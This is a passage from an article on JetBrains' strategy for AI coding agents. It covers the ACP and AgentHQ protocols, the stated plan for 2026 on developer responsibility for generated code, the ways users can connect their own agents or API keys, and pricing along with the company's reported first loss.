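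He replied that AgentHQ and ACP do different jobs. AgentHQ manages the tasks and permissions of agents inside GitHub and VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, while ACP only defines how an agent and an editor communicate. A company could therefore use AgentHQ to decide which agents its staff may run and still want a common way to connect those agents to an editor.

He advised people who build agents to follow their users, choosing AgentHQ if the users mostly work in GitHub and ACP if they use several editors. He told builders to support both if necessary rather than wait for one protocol to win. JetBrains would also adopt another standard, including one from Microsoft, if it became popular with developers.

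This is practical advice, but it weakens the main argument for a standard, because a builder who supports two protocols has two connections to maintain. Supporting a few protocols is still much less work than writing a plugin for every editor.

Shiryaev also wanted agents to move easily between JetBrains' IDEs and VS Code. JetBrains can't do this alone, because Microsoft decides what VS Code supports. When JetBrains joined ACP, Zed was still asking VS Code users to request ACP support.

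The post reads as company policy, despite its chatty tone. Shiryaev uses "I" when discussing the messages he received, but he states the position under the heading "Our stance at JetBrains" and writes "we" throughout. His title suggests that he helped shape the policy, though others at the company must have approved it.

### The plan for 2026

In the April 2026 post, Shiryaev extends the same neutrality to the more basic choice of whether to use AI at all. He describes two ways of writing code, by hand and with AI, and states that JetBrains considers neither better. The IDE should keep AI out of the way of people who prefer to type, and make delegating easy for those who prefer that, whether through the chat, the terminal or a special mode in which an agent works unattended for hours.

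He argues that people must answer for the code they ship, so the product should let developers read generated code, change it, undo it and see how it affects the rest of the project. JetBrains gives "no red code" as a starting point, meaning that an agent shouldn't leave behind errors that an IDE marks in red.

That is a low bar, because an IDE can often detect a misspelled function name, but a program that charges the wrong tax may contain no red code. Tests catch some of these mistakes if somebody has written the right ones. To catch the rest, the developer has to understand what the program should do.

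The unattended mode makes this harder because developers can't approve each command while away from their desks, so more of the checking has to wait until the agent finishes. By then it may have edited dozens of files. JetBrains calls such wide-ranging edits "a superpower", but only if the developer can fully inspect and correct them. The post includes no data on how well developers do this, or on whether they catch more mistakes in an IDE than elsewhere.

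Shiryaev accepts that some code needs less care. He calls programming for "disposable output" valid in the right context, presumably for something like a script that someone runs once and deletes. He writes that JetBrains' IDEs are for code people intend to keep.

Apart from his dig at the Ralph loop, these are JetBrains' commitments more than a personal manifesto.

### Bringing your own agent or key

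JetBrains lists four ways to connect AI to its IDEs, and they differ mainly in who charges the user for it:

| Route | How it works | Who charges for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| JetBrains AI subscription | JetBrains supplies the models and agents, including Junie and Claude Agent | JetBrains |
| Own API key | The user enters a code that gives access to a provider's models | The model provider |
| Account sign-in | The user logs in with an existing account, if the provider allows it | The model provider |
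| ACP agent | The user installs an agent from a list in the IDE or sets it up by hand | Usually the agent's maker or a model provider |

The routes overlap. Codex, for example, works with a JetBrains AI subscription, a ChatGPT account or an OpenAI API key. Cursor's agent is available through ACP, even though Cursor's code editor competes with JetBrains' own.

The options became easier to use within a few months. At first, ACP users had to edit a configuration file and register for JetBrains' AI chat. JetBrains later added the list of agents, from which users can install one with a single click, and confirmed that ACP agents need no JetBrains AI subscription. In late 2026, JetBrains was advertising the same freedom for Air, its newer product for running several agents together. Each provider still sets its own prices and usage limits.

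### Pricing and JetBrains' commercial interest

In October 2025, LeadDev's *Breaking down JetBrains' complex AI agent strategy* reported that recent pricing changes had frustrated users just as JetBrains was offering them more agents. Nothing links Shiryaev to the pricing decisions. Unhappy customers can bypass JetBrains' AI subscription, but they may still pay for the IDE, and they have to pay another company for the AI unless they choose a free model.

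JetBrains gives up some AI revenue when a customer brings another company's agent, but it is more likely to keep that customer in its IDE, the product it has sold for decades. A developer who can use Cursor's agent inside PyCharm has less reason to switch to Cursor's editor. Supporting other companies' agents therefore suits JetBrains, though customers also benefit because they can change agents without changing editors.

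The bigger threat is that developers stop using IDEs altogether. *JetBrains posts a loss (but revenue is up)*, an October 2026 article by the technology journalist Anderson (2026), discussed a report of the company's first recorded loss. Revenue had risen 6.26% to a record, but staff costs had risen 34.2%. Anderson stressed that JetBrains was not in financial trouble and thought the figures fitted a company looking for new products in AI. He was more worried that many developers on the forum Hacker News were cancelling their subscriptions. One developer, who had used IDEs since 1992, had hardly opened an IDE since adopting AI tools.

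These developers dispute the April post's central claim that an IDE is still the best place to read and take responsibility for code. But they are self-selected, since people who are content with their IDE have less reason to join a discussion about JetBrains' losses. Anderson was using IDEs more than he had for some time, to move an old Windows program to newer technology. He was using little AI, partly because it didn't seem suited to the work and partly to keep his costs down.
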